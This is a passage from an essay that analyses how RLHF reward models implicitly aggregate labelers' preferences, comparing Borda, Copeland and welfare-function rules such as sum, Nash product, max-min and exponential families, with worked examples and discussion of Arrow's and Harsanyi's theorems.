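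In RLHF, the sampled answers usually come from the language model itself. The data would favor the balanced answer if the model often discourages people from quitting their jobs, and encouragement if it rarely does. Near-duplicates of C would help B in the same way.

### Arguments for and against Borda's rule

Borda's rule favors options that are broadly acceptable. In the example, nobody ranks B last, while 45 percent rank A last. A chatbot has to answer everyone who asks, so an answer that nobody minds much seems a sensible default. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. The rule also respects unanimity and always produces a ranking, even when majorities form a cycle.

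Another advantage of the Borda count is that it treats people equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is its average percentile in people's rankings. Everyone's percentiles span the same range, so nobody gains influence by having larger rewards. The rule still uses more information than a majority vote, because someone who places ten answers between A and B affects the gap between their scores more than someone who ranks A and B next to each other.

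The same percentiles can be a poor guide to how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 percent of people value one answer at 10 and the rest value it at 0. A second answer is worth 3 to 90 percent of people and 1 to the others, and a third is worth 2 to everyone. A 60 percent majority prefers the first answer to each of the others, and it has the highest average reward, at 6 against 2.8 and 2. Borda's rule still picks the second answer over the first, by 0.60 to 0.57, because 90 percent of people prefer the second to the third.

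Another complaint, a classic one that Halpern and colleagues relay, is that rewarding broad, moderate acceptability favors bland answers over distinctive ones, which attract both strong support and strong opposition. This may not matter for a recipe, but someone who asks for a poem may want the sort that half of all readers would dislike.

The oldest objection to Borda's rule is that it can ignore a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a case like the one above, in which three of five people rank blue first and red still wins by 7 points to 6, and calls the result counterintuitive. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* describes the mathematician Donald Saari's defense of Borda as arguably the most systematic, but argues against it.

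For reward models, the dependence on C looks like a more serious problem than overruling the 55 percent majority. Reasonable people can prefer a compromise to a narrow majority's favorite. A rule is much harder to defend if its choice between A and B depends on how often a language model happened to write C. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that developers apply Borda's rule even when they mean to stay neutral about aggregation. The sampling distribution they use with it also affects the aggregation, whether or not they intend it to.

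### Giving each answer a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect hidden context, which they called distributional preference learning. Their reward model outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing y over z is the chance that a draw from y's distribution exceeds a draw from z's:

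$$P(y \succ z) \;=\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right)$$

Another version spreads probability over ten fixed reward levels. In both versions, a wide distribution is meant to show that people or criteria disagree about an answer, and more data would not narrow it.

The first test of the theory used artificial data, with answers numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's reward equals its number. Above 0.8, half of the choices use a reward of twice the number and the other half use zero. The average reward therefore rises steadily to 1, while the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 where disagreement starts. An ordinary fit followed the Borda score, not the average reward. The new method gave the disputed answers wide distributions.

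The main experiment used a data set from Anthropic in which labelers judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. With the original labels, the reward models could predict the criterion from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness part asked for something harmful. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human labelers, it agreed with them 63 percent of the time. The team then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a small open model.

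They tested these on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. A separate test measured how often the reward model agreed with human labelers about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. The "cautious" rows below score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

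| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

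The method did detect the mixture. In the normal version, differences between answers explained 89 percent of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined.

The drop in harmful choices came from the cautious scoring, without which both new models did worse than the ordinary one. Scoring by the 1st percentile is a different aggregation rule, under which a small group's strong objection can keep an answer from being chosen. That suits a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but it would also give a few labelers a near veto over harmless answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

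The evidence is also fairly thin. The normal version's improvement from 25.1 to 20.3 percent is a difference of nine of the 187 pairs, although the ten-level version improved more. The team scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot on the new rewards. The formula also assumes that the two rewards are drawn independently, but a labeler who cares about safety will apply that concern to both answers.

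### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this and treat the minority's labels as noise. Discarding those labels changes the voting rule. The proof above still applies, but each P is now 1 or 0, so the sum on the left side counts how many other answers a given answer beats by majority. Ranking answers by that count is Copeland's rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that a reward model fit to majority labels produces this ranking, again assuming that all pairs are compared equally often and rewards are unrestricted.

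In the novel example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. When labelers give complete rankings, this method always ranks a Condorcet winner first and respects unanimity. However, it ignores the size of each majority. A's 55 percent majority over C counts as much as B's 100 percent majority over C, and the 45 percent who rank A last have no influence on A's reward. This removes errors if the labelers share a standard and sometimes make mistakes, but it discards the minority's preferences if they differ in values.

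Majority labels also make the size of reward gaps meaningless, even though policy training depends on it. An answer that wins every contest has no finite best reward, as Glickman notes for chess players who win all their games. Every Condorcet winner wins all its contests under majority labels, so a penalty or an early end to training has to stop its reward from growing. Suppose each pair contributes one majority label and the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards. The gap between A and B is then about 1.8 with λ = 0.1 and about 3.4 with λ = 0.01, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases.

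### When one person labels each pair

Xiao and colleagues set out to explain why RLHF works well even though Borda's rule can fail to pick a majority's favorite. Developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, so every recorded share is already 1 or 0. They prove that if exactly one person labels each pair, the fit puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and reproduces the full majority ranking whenever the majorities form one.

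The theorem is correct once a small penalty keeps the rewards finite, but "majority" here means the one person who labeled the pair. Suppose a different labeler, drawn at random, judges each of the three pairs in the novel example. There are three possible outcomes:

- A wins both of its contests with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or 30 percent.
- B wins both of its contests with probability 45 percent, since everyone prefers B to C.
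- The labels form a cycle with probability 25 percent, and all three answers get equal rewards.

The fit always agrees with the recorded labels, yet it puts the population's Condorcet winner first less than a third of the time. If one labeler ranks all the answers to a prompt, as InstructGPT's contractors did, the fit for that prompt reproduces that person's ranking. A network that learns from many similar prompts in effect combines many labelers' preferences again, which probably moves it back toward Borda's rule. The theorem therefore does little to explain RLHF's success. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities in practice "largely incidental" and recommend majority labels if developers start collecting several labels per pair, though they acknowledge that this would take many more labelers and much more data.

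They also ask whether a language model should have a single winner. They suggest that if 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers, the model could give that answer 60 percent of the time. For more than two answers, they propose dividing people into groups that each fit a Bradley-Terry model, then averaging the groups' answer probabilities, weighted by group size. As an approximation, they use the share of people who rank each answer first. In the novel example, that gives A 55 percent, B 45 percent and C 0 percent. Converting the pooled fit's rewards into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce formula gives A 33 percent, B 55 percent and C 12 percent.

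Pairwise choices alone don't determine those first-place shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied rules that give an answer a fixed number of points for each position in a person's ranking, and proved that Borda's is the only one whose result can be computed from pairwise shares. They also showed that pairwise shares are enough for Copeland's rule. A developer who records pairwise shares can therefore switch between Borda and Copeland later, but one who wants to count first places has to ask labelers for their favorite among all the answers.

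## Social welfare functions for combining individual rewards

Developers can avoid the hidden voting rule by fitting a separate reward for each labeler, or for each group of like-minded labelers, and combining these rewards with a social welfare function of their choice. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) recommends this because it separates the statistical task of learning what each labeler or group wants from the normative task of deciding how to weigh them against each other. The approach assumes that one person's reward can be compared with another's, which choice data alone don't establish.

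### Sum, product and minimum

The utilitarian function adds the individual rewards. The Nash function multiplies them, so it needs rewards that are never negative. The max-min function, also called egalitarian, takes the lowest one. Suppose three labelers value answer X at 3, 3 and 0, and all three value answer Y at 1.8. The utilitarian function ranks X higher, with a total of 6 against 5.4, while the Nash and max-min functions rank Y higher because both give X a score of 0.

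| Function | X = (3, 3, 0) | Y = (1.8, 1.8, 1.8) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 5.4 | X |
| Product | 0 | 5.83 | Y |
| Minimum | 0 | 1.8 | Y |

A majority vote picks X by two to one, and would still pick X if the third labeler valued it at −100. Summing the labelers' values also picks X here, but would pick Y if the third labeler valued X below −0.6.

The minimum depends only on the worst-off person's reward, so (1, 5) and (1, 1) tie. Moulin's textbook chapter on these functions, *Cardinal Welfarism*, therefore treats a refinement called leximin as the proper egalitarian rule. Leximin compares the lowest rewards first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on, so it ranks (1, 5) above (1, 1).

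### Two families with one parameter

The sum, the product and the minimum are all special cases of the power mean:

$$M_p(r) \;=\; \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At p = 1, the power mean is the average reward, which ranks answers in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the product. It approaches the lowest reward as p goes to minus infinity and the highest as p goes to plus infinity. Lowering p gives more influence to people with low rewards. The ranking of X and Y switches at p = 0.79.

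Power means need positive rewards, while rewards fitted with the Plackett-Luce model can have either sign. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family that accepts both:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) \;=\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

When α is close to 0, exp(αr) is about 1 + αr and log(1 + z) is about z, so the formula gives the average reward. The next term of the approximation adds α/2 times the variance of the rewards, so a small negative α subtracts a penalty for inequality. When α is very negative, the lowest reward accounts for almost all of the sum, so the formula returns that reward. When α is very large, it returns the highest reward.

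If everyone has the same reward, the score equals that reward, so Y scores 1.8 whatever α is. The score of X depends on α:

| α | Score of X | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| +∞ | 3 | X |
| 1 | 2.62 | X |
| 0 | 2 | X |
| −0.1 | 1.90 | X |
| −0.2 | 1.79 | Y |
| −1 | 1.00 | Y |
| −∞ | 0 | Y |

The switch comes at about α = −0.19. Each score in the table is the reward that would be as good as X if all three labelers had it. Someone can therefore choose α by deciding how large an equal reward would have to be to match (3, 3, 0).

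The exponential family is the logarithm of a power mean of the exponentials of the rewards, with α as the power. In the Plackett-Luce model, these exponentials are the weights that determine how often a person chooses each answer. Averaging people's rewards (the utilitarian function) therefore ranks answers in the same order as multiplying people's weights (the Nash function).

### Six axioms and the rules they allow

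Park and colleagues support their family of aggregation rules with six axioms from welfare economics. Each axiom restricts how a rule may rank reward profiles, which are lists of rewards, one per person.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising one person's reward and lowering nobody's raises the score | (2, 1) beats (1, 1) |
| Symmetry | It doesn't matter who has which reward | (3, 0) ties with (0, 3) |
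| Continuity | Tiny changes in rewards don't reverse a clear ranking | (1, 9) beats (1, 1), so it also beats (1 + ε, 1 + ε) if ε is small enough |
| Independence of unconcerned agents | People with the same reward either way don't affect the comparison | (3, 0, c) against (1, 1, c) has the same result for every c |
| Translation independence | Adding the same constant to all rewards changes no ranking | (3, 0) against (1, 1) has the same result as (8, 5) against (6, 6) |
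| Pigou-Dalton transfer | Narrowing the gap between two people, with their total unchanged, never lowers the score | (1, 1) is at least as good as (2, 0) |

Park and colleagues state without proof that only the exponential family satisfies all six, but most of the argument is short. It starts from a theorem that Moulin reports. With at least three people, any ranking that is continuous and ignores unconcerned people comes from a sum of separate terms, one per person. Symmetry makes the terms the same function g for everyone, and monotonicity makes g increasing, so the score is the sum of g(r) over all people.

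Translation independence determines the shape of g. If we add c to every reward, the new sum of g(r + c) must rank all profiles as the old one did. Two sums of this kind agree on every ranking only if one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

$$g(x+c) \;=\; k(c)\,g(x) + m(c)$$

Differentiating with respect to x gives g′(x + c) = k(c) g′(x), so the slope of g changes by the same factor over every interval of length c. Only a constant or an exponential slope does this, so g(x) is either x or exp(αx)/α, up to an additive constant and a positive multiple. Averaging g over people and then applying the inverse of g gives the formula for Agg.

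Scale independence, an alternative to translation independence, requires rankings to stay the same when we multiply everyone's reward by the same positive number. Multiplying x by a given number must then change the slope of g by a factor that doesn't depend on x. This makes g a power or a logarithm, which leads to the power means.

Among the rules with a finite parameter in the two families, only the sum satisfies both conditions. In the exponential family, doubling all rewards has the same effect on the ranking as doubling α. At α = −0.1, X beats Y, but the doubled profiles (6, 6, 0) and (3.6, 3.6, 3.6) score 3.58 and 3.6, so Y wins. A value of α is therefore meaningful only relative to a unit of reward. In the Plackett-Luce model, the noise in people's choices sets that unit, so the same α could favor a different answer if every labeler became twice as consistent.

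Rankings by the power means depend on where the zero point of the rewards is set. Y beats X under the Nash function, but adding 5 to every reward reverses the order, giving 8 × 8 × 5 = 320 for X and 6.8³ = 314 for Y. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to make all rewards positive and note that a different constant can change which policy is best.

### Positive α violates the transfer principle

The family fails at least one of the six axioms when α is positive, although Park and colleagues present it as satisfying all six for α of either sign. At α = 1, the profile (0, 2) scores 1.43 and (1, 1) scores 1, so the more unequal of two profiles with the same total gets the higher score.

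The same holds for every positive α. Suppose Ann has less than Ben and we move a little reward from Ben to Ann. The sum of g rises or stays the same only if g is at least as steep at Ann's reward as at Ben's. The slope of g must therefore never increase, but exp(αx) increases whenever α is positive. Only zero and negative values of α remain. At zero the score is the sum of rewards, which the transfer leaves unchanged, so the axiom would exclude the sum too if it required the transfer to raise the score, as Park and colleagues' wording does.

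Moulin shows that the transfer principle holds exactly when g is concave, which rules out powers above 1. The survey *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) reports a theorem that the transfer principle and translation independence together allow only sums and exponential rules with a negative exponent. The theorem uses a weaker independence condition, so it also permits extra weight for people who are worse off. Zhong and colleagues also restrict their power means to powers of at most 1.

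Two of the axioms in Park and colleagues' appendix also appear to be misprinted. The translation axiom lets the added constant differ from person to person, and d'Aspremont and Gevers show that the sum is the only function that satisfies this version along with continuity, symmetry and monotonicity. The transfer axiom describes a change that shifts two people's rewards by the same amount in the same direction, so the gap between them stays the same. Read literally, it ranks (0, 1) above (1, 2), which contradicts monotonicity. The intended axioms are clear from the sources cited in the appendix, but positive α still fails when the misprints are corrected.

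The infinite values of α also fail, because the minimum and the maximum violate monotonicity. Leximin is monotonic but not continuous, since it ranks (1, 9) above (1, 1) but below (1 + ε, 1 + ε) for every positive ε. In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, Park and colleagues used α = −∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞, of which only −1 and 0 satisfy all six axioms. The error did little harm there, because the three rewards they combined stood for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and trading one of these for another in a summary treats nobody unfairly. It would matter if a developer chose α = 1 for real groups of users, believing that the axioms guaranteed some concern for the worst off.

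The axioms also don't determine the size of the gaps between scores, which matters when a policy is trained with the usual KL penalty. They concern only the order of profiles, so any increasing transformation of the score satisfies them equally well. Park and colleagues give a second version of their formula without the logarithm and call it equivalent, since it has the same optimal policy. That is true if the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, but the KL penalty can make the two versions produce different policies. For example, if α is −1, β is 0.2, and the reference model gives X and Y equally often, the trained policy gives Y 98 percent of the time with the logarithm and 73 percent without it.

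### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, which makes it relevant here, because a policy is a lottery over answers. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
2. The group's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
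3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if everyone prefers one of them, the group does too.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. By the third premise, the group's value for a lottery depends only on the expected utility it gives each person. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, the first premise puts each person's expected utility halfway between what the two lotteries would give, and the second puts the group's value halfway too. A function that always takes midpoints to midpoints is linear, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant. The theorem doesn't make the weights equal, which requires symmetry and a common scale for people's utilities.

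Suppose Ann values the encouraging answer A at 3, the balanced answer B at 1 and the discouraging answer C at 0, while Ben values them at 0, 1 and 3. With α = −1, A and C each score 0.64 and B scores 1, so training favors B. But a policy that gives A half the time and C the other half gives both people an expected reward of 1.5, so both would prefer it to always getting B. Leaving aside the KL penalty, policy training maximizes an expected score, as the second premise requires, so any score that isn't a weighted sum of individual rewards will violate unanimity about policies in some cases. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by computing each party's expected reward first and then applying the welfare function. This keeps the third premise but gives up the second when the welfare function is the product or the minimum.

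Harsanyi's first premise is a poor fit for rewards inferred from choices between answers. The labelers never choose between gambles, so the Plackett-Luce model doesn't imply that a person would accept an even chance of rewards 3 and 0 in place of a certain 1.5. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected more generally that even utilities taken from choices between gambles describe a person's attitude to risk and need not measure how well off the person is, so Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of welfare.

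The economist Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967 with an example that d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss. Suppose one answer pleases only Ann, another pleases only Ben, and the group is indifferent between the two. Under expected utility, the group must also be indifferent between either answer and a coin toss to choose one, even though the toss gives both people a chance of getting the answer they like. Harsanyi thought rationality required groups to follow expected utility as much as individuals. Diamond's objection seems stronger for chatbots than for single decisions, because a chatbot answers similar questions many times, and a mixed policy gives both kinds of user what they want about half the time.

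The third premise is the hardest to reject. The odds here are the policy's own probabilities, which developers know, so there is less reason for the usual worry that people may agree on a gamble only because they disagree about the odds.

The theorem gives a good reason to add utilities that already measure welfare on a common scale. It gives much less reason to add fitted rewards, which may not satisfy its first premise.

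### Choosing between the three functions

The standard objection to the sum is that it can sacrifice one person for small gains to many others. The minimum can give up large gains to many people for a small gain to the worst-off person. With 1,000 users, for example, it ranks an answer worth 1.1 to everyone above an answer worth 3 to 999 of them and 1 to the last.

Moulin compares the functions in a case that resembles a policy. People share a room with a radio, each of them likes exactly one of five stations, and a manager decides what share of the time to play each. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives all the time to the most popular station. Maximizing the minimum gives each station a fifth of the time, regardless of how many fans it has. Maximizing the product gives each station a share proportional to its number of fans, so a station that 60 percent of people like plays 60 percent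 of the time. Moulin finds this proportional split the most appealing when the stations differ only in their music.

Which social welfare function seems right depends on what the utilities measure. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can help only one, Moulin thinks it is obvious that the rescuer should choose the boat with the most people, which maximizes the sum of utilities. But if listeners far from home share a radio and each station carries news from a different town, giving each station equal time makes a lot of sense.

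These cases suggest that one welfare function may not suit every prompt. Disagreement about answer length resembles the disagreement about music. When an answer to a medical question could seriously harm a few users, their interests look more like needs, and a function closer to the minimum is easier to defend. We can't make this distinction with a single α for all prompts unless the fitted rewards already reflect how much is at stake.

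The three functions also respond differently to arbitrary choices in how we measure utility. Moulin notes that, of the three, only the sum gives the same ranking when we shift one person's zero point, and only the product does when we rescale one person's unit. Leximin's ranking stays the same when we apply the same increasing transformation to everyone's utility. Since Plackett-Luce rewards have no natural zero, the sum's insensitivity to zero points is an advantage over the product.

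Nash originally applied the product to bargaining, where zero is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Language models have no obvious equivalent of that outcome. Park and colleagues mention the option of measuring each person's reward from that person's lowest one, but then adding a single terrible answer to the set can change which of the other answers wins.

The minimum also penalizes answers whose rewards are hard to estimate, even if nobody dislikes them. Suppose every labeler values an answer at 2, and the estimates of their rewards have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of 10 estimates is then about 1.2 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 is about 0.4.

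### Who should set the parameter

Neither set of axioms determines the parameter, which expresses how much inequality matters. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that fully rational observers can disagree completely about this, and that the theory can clarify their disagreement but not settle it.

One option is to let the user choose the social welfare function. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that allocate limited resources, for instance in public health, where a health worker might ask to prioritize both low-income and older people. A language model writes many candidate reward functions, a separate component scores how well each candidate serves each request, and the user chooses whether the sum, the product or the minimum of those scores decides the winner. When a language model chose the winner instead, it often heavily favored one group, and it sometimes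 picked a candidate that was worse for both groups than another on the list. An explicit function prevents the latter mistake. However, the "voters" here are the user's own requests, and a user has a much better claim to choose how to balance their own goals than a developer has to choose how to balance the interests of strangers.

Another approach is to infer the function from past decisions. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, ask which function public health officials had in mind when they closed schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, which helped medically vulnerable people at the expense of students and parents. They assume that the decision maker follows a power mean and that the utilities of everyone affected are known. Each choice then provides evidence about p. An official who picks (3, 0) over (1, 1) must have a p above 0.63. If the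 same official picks Y over X in the earlier example, p must also be below 0.79.

With more people, the preferred option in a single comparison can switch back and forth several times as p changes, so finding p takes more data. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, for d people, the number of comparisons needed grows with log d if each person's weight is known, and in proportion to d log d if the weights must also be learned. They also allow for inconsistent decisions with a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between the logarithms of the two options' power means.

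Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from a US nonprofit that distributes donated food. An earlier project had estimated how much 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organizations, valued each possible destination for a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues used these utilities but simulated the decisions. They picked a value of p and random weights, generated noisy judgments from them, and checked whether their algorithm could recover p and the weights. Its estimates became more accurate with more data and less noise, although estimates of p from pairwise choices varied more when p was negative.

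The experiment shows that the method works if the decision maker follows a power mean, but not that any official or nonprofit follows one. One of the simulated decision makers had p = 2.72, which violates the transfer principle, so the method can also learn a welfare function that favors inequality. A learned p describes someone's past decisions, and a developer who adopts it still needs a reason to think those decisions were fair.

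Applying the method to reward models would also require a record of decisions between reward profiles, which RLHF doesn't produce. Labelers choose between answers based on their own preferences or a developer's instructions, and never see what an answer is worth to anyone else. A developer could show reward profiles to a panel and ask which are better, but the panel would first need to know how a reward of 3 for one person compares with a reward of 1 for another.

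## Comparing one person's reward with another's

Arrow wanted a theory of group decisions that didn't require weighing one person's gain against another's. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he noted that economists had fallen back on a weaker standard, under which a state is optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. If Ann prefers one of two answers and Ben prefers the other, both answers meet that standard, so it can't settle the conflict. Arrow asked whether people's rankings could be used to settle such conflicts.

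### Arrow's theorem

Conitzer and colleagues state the theorem for an RLHF audience. With at least three answers, it places four conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- **Any rankings:** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Consistency of the result:** The group ranking is complete and transitive, so if the group puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
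- **Unanimity:** If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence:** The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that only dictatorships meet all four conditions. A dictator here is a fixed person whose every preference becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

A case with two people shows the source of the problem. Ann ranks the answers A, B, C, and Cara ranks them B, C, A. Under independence, the group's ranking of two answers depends only on who prefers which. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that if we also assume a slightly stronger form of unanimity, it doesn't matter which two answers are being compared. The group must therefore resolve every conflict between Ann and Cara in the same way: Ann always wins, Cara always wins, or they always tie. If they always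 tie, A ties with B and A ties with C, so B and C should tie as well. But both women prefer B to C, so unanimity requires the group to rank B above C. This rules out ties, so either Ann or Cara must be a dictator.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that rules based on rankings have to weaken independence, as Borda's rule does.

### Which comparisons each rule needs

Amartya Sen suggested keeping independence and using more information. In his framework, each person has a numerical welfare level for each option, and an assumption specifies which changes to these numbers are meaningless. A rule must give the same ranking before and after any such change. Fewer rules meet this requirement as more changes are treated as meaningless.

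Knowing how strong each person's preferences are relative to that person's other preferences isn't enough to escape Arrow's theorem. If each person's rewards have their own arbitrary zero and unit, we can turn Ann's rewards of 3 and 1 for two answers into 100 and 0, or any other two numbers in the same order. A third answer could provide a scale, but the independence condition rules out using it. The rewards therefore carry no more usable information than a ranking, and Arrow's theorem again implies a dictatorship. Rewards that developers fit separately for each labeler have this problem, because one person's choices fix neither the zero nor the unit.

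The table shows which rules become possible as more comparisons between people become meaningful. The first five rows are based on d'Aspremont and Gevers. The last two follow from the translation and scale conditions on the exponential family and the power means.

| What we can compare between people | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; we know only rankings | A separate increasing transformation for each person | Dictatorship |
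| Nothing; we know each person's relative gaps | A separate zero and unit for each person | Dictatorship |
| Gains and losses | A separate zero for each person, a common change of unit | Sum |
| Levels | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Leximin |
| Levels and gains | A common change of zero and unit | Sum and leximin, among others |
| Levels and gains, with a fixed unit | A common change of zero | Also the exponential family |
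| Levels and gains, with a fixed zero | A common change of unit | Also the power means, including the product |

All rows require independence and unanimity, and those below the dictatorships also require that people's names don't matter. The leximin row further requires that indifferent people don't affect the result, and it excludes the reversed form of leximin that favors the best-off.

The proof for the sum is short with two people. Suppose the profiles are (3, 0) and (1, 1), with Ann's reward first. The zero point of Ann's reward scale is arbitrary, so we can subtract 1 from both of her rewards, which leaves (2, 0) and (0, 1). Since names don't matter, (2, 0) ties with (0, 2), and (0, 2) beats (0, 1) by unanimity. So (3, 0), which has the larger sum, wins. In the same way, any conflict between two people reduces to whether one gains more than the other loses.

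This argument for the sum is weaker than it may seem because, as D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge, the assumption of free zero points already rules out any concern for how welfare is distributed. If we can't tell who is worse off, no rule can favor that person, but it doesn't follow that worse-off people deserve no priority. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls the assumption somewhat arbitrary and derives the sum in a setting where we can compare welfare levels too.

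### Moving one labeler's zero point

Suppose Ann values answer A at 2 and answer B at 0, while Ben values A at 0 and B at 1. Now add 3 to all of one labeler's rewards:

| Change | Rewards for A (Ann, Ben) | Rewards for B (Ann, Ben) | Max-min picks | Sum picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to Ben's rewards | (2, 3) | (0, 4) | A | A, by 5 to 4 |
| Add 3 to Ann's rewards | (5, 0) | (3, 1) | B | A, by 5 to 4 |

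In both rows, Ann picks A 88 percent of the time and Ben picks B 73 percent of the time, because constants cancel in the Plackett-Luce model. We therefore can't distinguish the two cases with any amount of choice data. Yet the person who could end up badly off is Ann in the first row and Ben in the second. The max-min function's answer therefore depends entirely on a convention, while the sum is higher for A in both rows.

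The Nash product and the exponential family with α = −1 reverse in the same way. Park and colleagues, who use that family, assume that everyone's rewards lie between the same two bounds. This limits how far a zero point can move but does not fix it. For example, bounds of −5 and 5 allow both rows of the table.

### Does consistency show strength of feeling?

The sum avoids the problem of zero points but still needs a common unit. Suppose Ann now picks A 95 percent of the time and Ben picks B 70 percent of the time. The fitted gaps are 2.94 for Ann and 0.85 for Ben, so the sum favors A.

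Each gap is measured in units of that person's own noise, so B would win if Ben's noise were more than about 3.5 times Ann's. At four times, for example, his gap would be 3.4 in her units. Changing a person's unit has the same effect as changing that person's weight in the sum, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that technical arguments for aggregating preferences usually rest on this theorem. Zhong and colleagues describe equal weights as a normative choice.

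Adding people's fitted rewards gives very consistent labelers a lot of influence. Someone who picks A over B 99.9 percent of the time has a reward gap of 6.9, which outweighs eight people who each pick B 70 percent of the time.

How consistently a person chooses one answer over another is reasonable evidence of how strongly they prefer it, since people waver more between answers they value about equally. Consistency is much weaker evidence for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. A labeler who always picks the shorter answer will be very consistent but may not care about the outcome at all. Another may care deeply about how people treat animals and still waver over the question about disciplining pets, because both answers have merit.

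*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also using how long labelers take to choose. It assumes that a labeler's leaning drifts toward the better answer at a rate V equal to the difference in utility, while also fluctuating at random. The labeler chooses when the leaning reaches a threshold b on either side. In the standard version of this model, the log-odds of choosing the better answer are 2bV, so a consistent labeler may have strong preferences or may be cautious, with a high threshold. If p is the share of choices that go to the better answer, the average time is (2p − 1)b/V, so we can calculate V and b from the odds and the average time. With the percentages above, Ben's estimated preference is stronger than Ann's if Ann takes more than about eight times as long as Ben to choose.

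Response times can thus separate caution from strength of preference, which choices alone can't do. But the calculation assumes that everyone's leaning fluctuates equally fast. If Ann's fluctuations, threshold and drift were all twice as large, her choices and response times would stay the same. Comparing people therefore still requires a convention, now about noise per second instead of noise per choice. The paper tested the method on simulated data and on people's choices between earlier and later payments. When people compare chatbot answers, their reading speed would also affect the response times.

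### Just noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a way to compare different people's pleasure, writing that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". Psychologists call the smallest change that a person detects with a given probability, usually 75 percent, a just noticeable difference. In the Plackett-Luce model, a 75 percent choice share means odds of 3 to 1, which is a reward gap of 1.10 for every labeler. Adding fitted rewards therefore counts every labeler's just noticeable difference equally, as Edgeworth proposed. Ann's gap of 2.94 is about 2.7 just noticeable differences, and Ben's is about 0.8.

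Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, defend the proposal with an axiom. They start from Luce's 1956 observation that nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but anyone can taste the difference if enough grains are added. Preferences therefore have a natural step size, and we can measure a large difference by counting the steps in it.

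Their axiom, called Consistency, concerns changes to one person's goods while everyone else's stay the same. Society should prefer such a change exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent when that person can't tell the difference. If Ann's utility rises by one of her steps, society's must then rise by one of its own steps, whatever the others have. The same is true of Ben. Society's utility must therefore be a sum in which each person's utility is divided by the size of that person's step. (The formula is exact only for options that lie whole steps apart.)

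Some common moral judgments fit this rule. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred meters between the parking lot and the office, while a healthy colleague may not. A starving person notices what a dollar buys, but someone who spends $500 a day doesn't.

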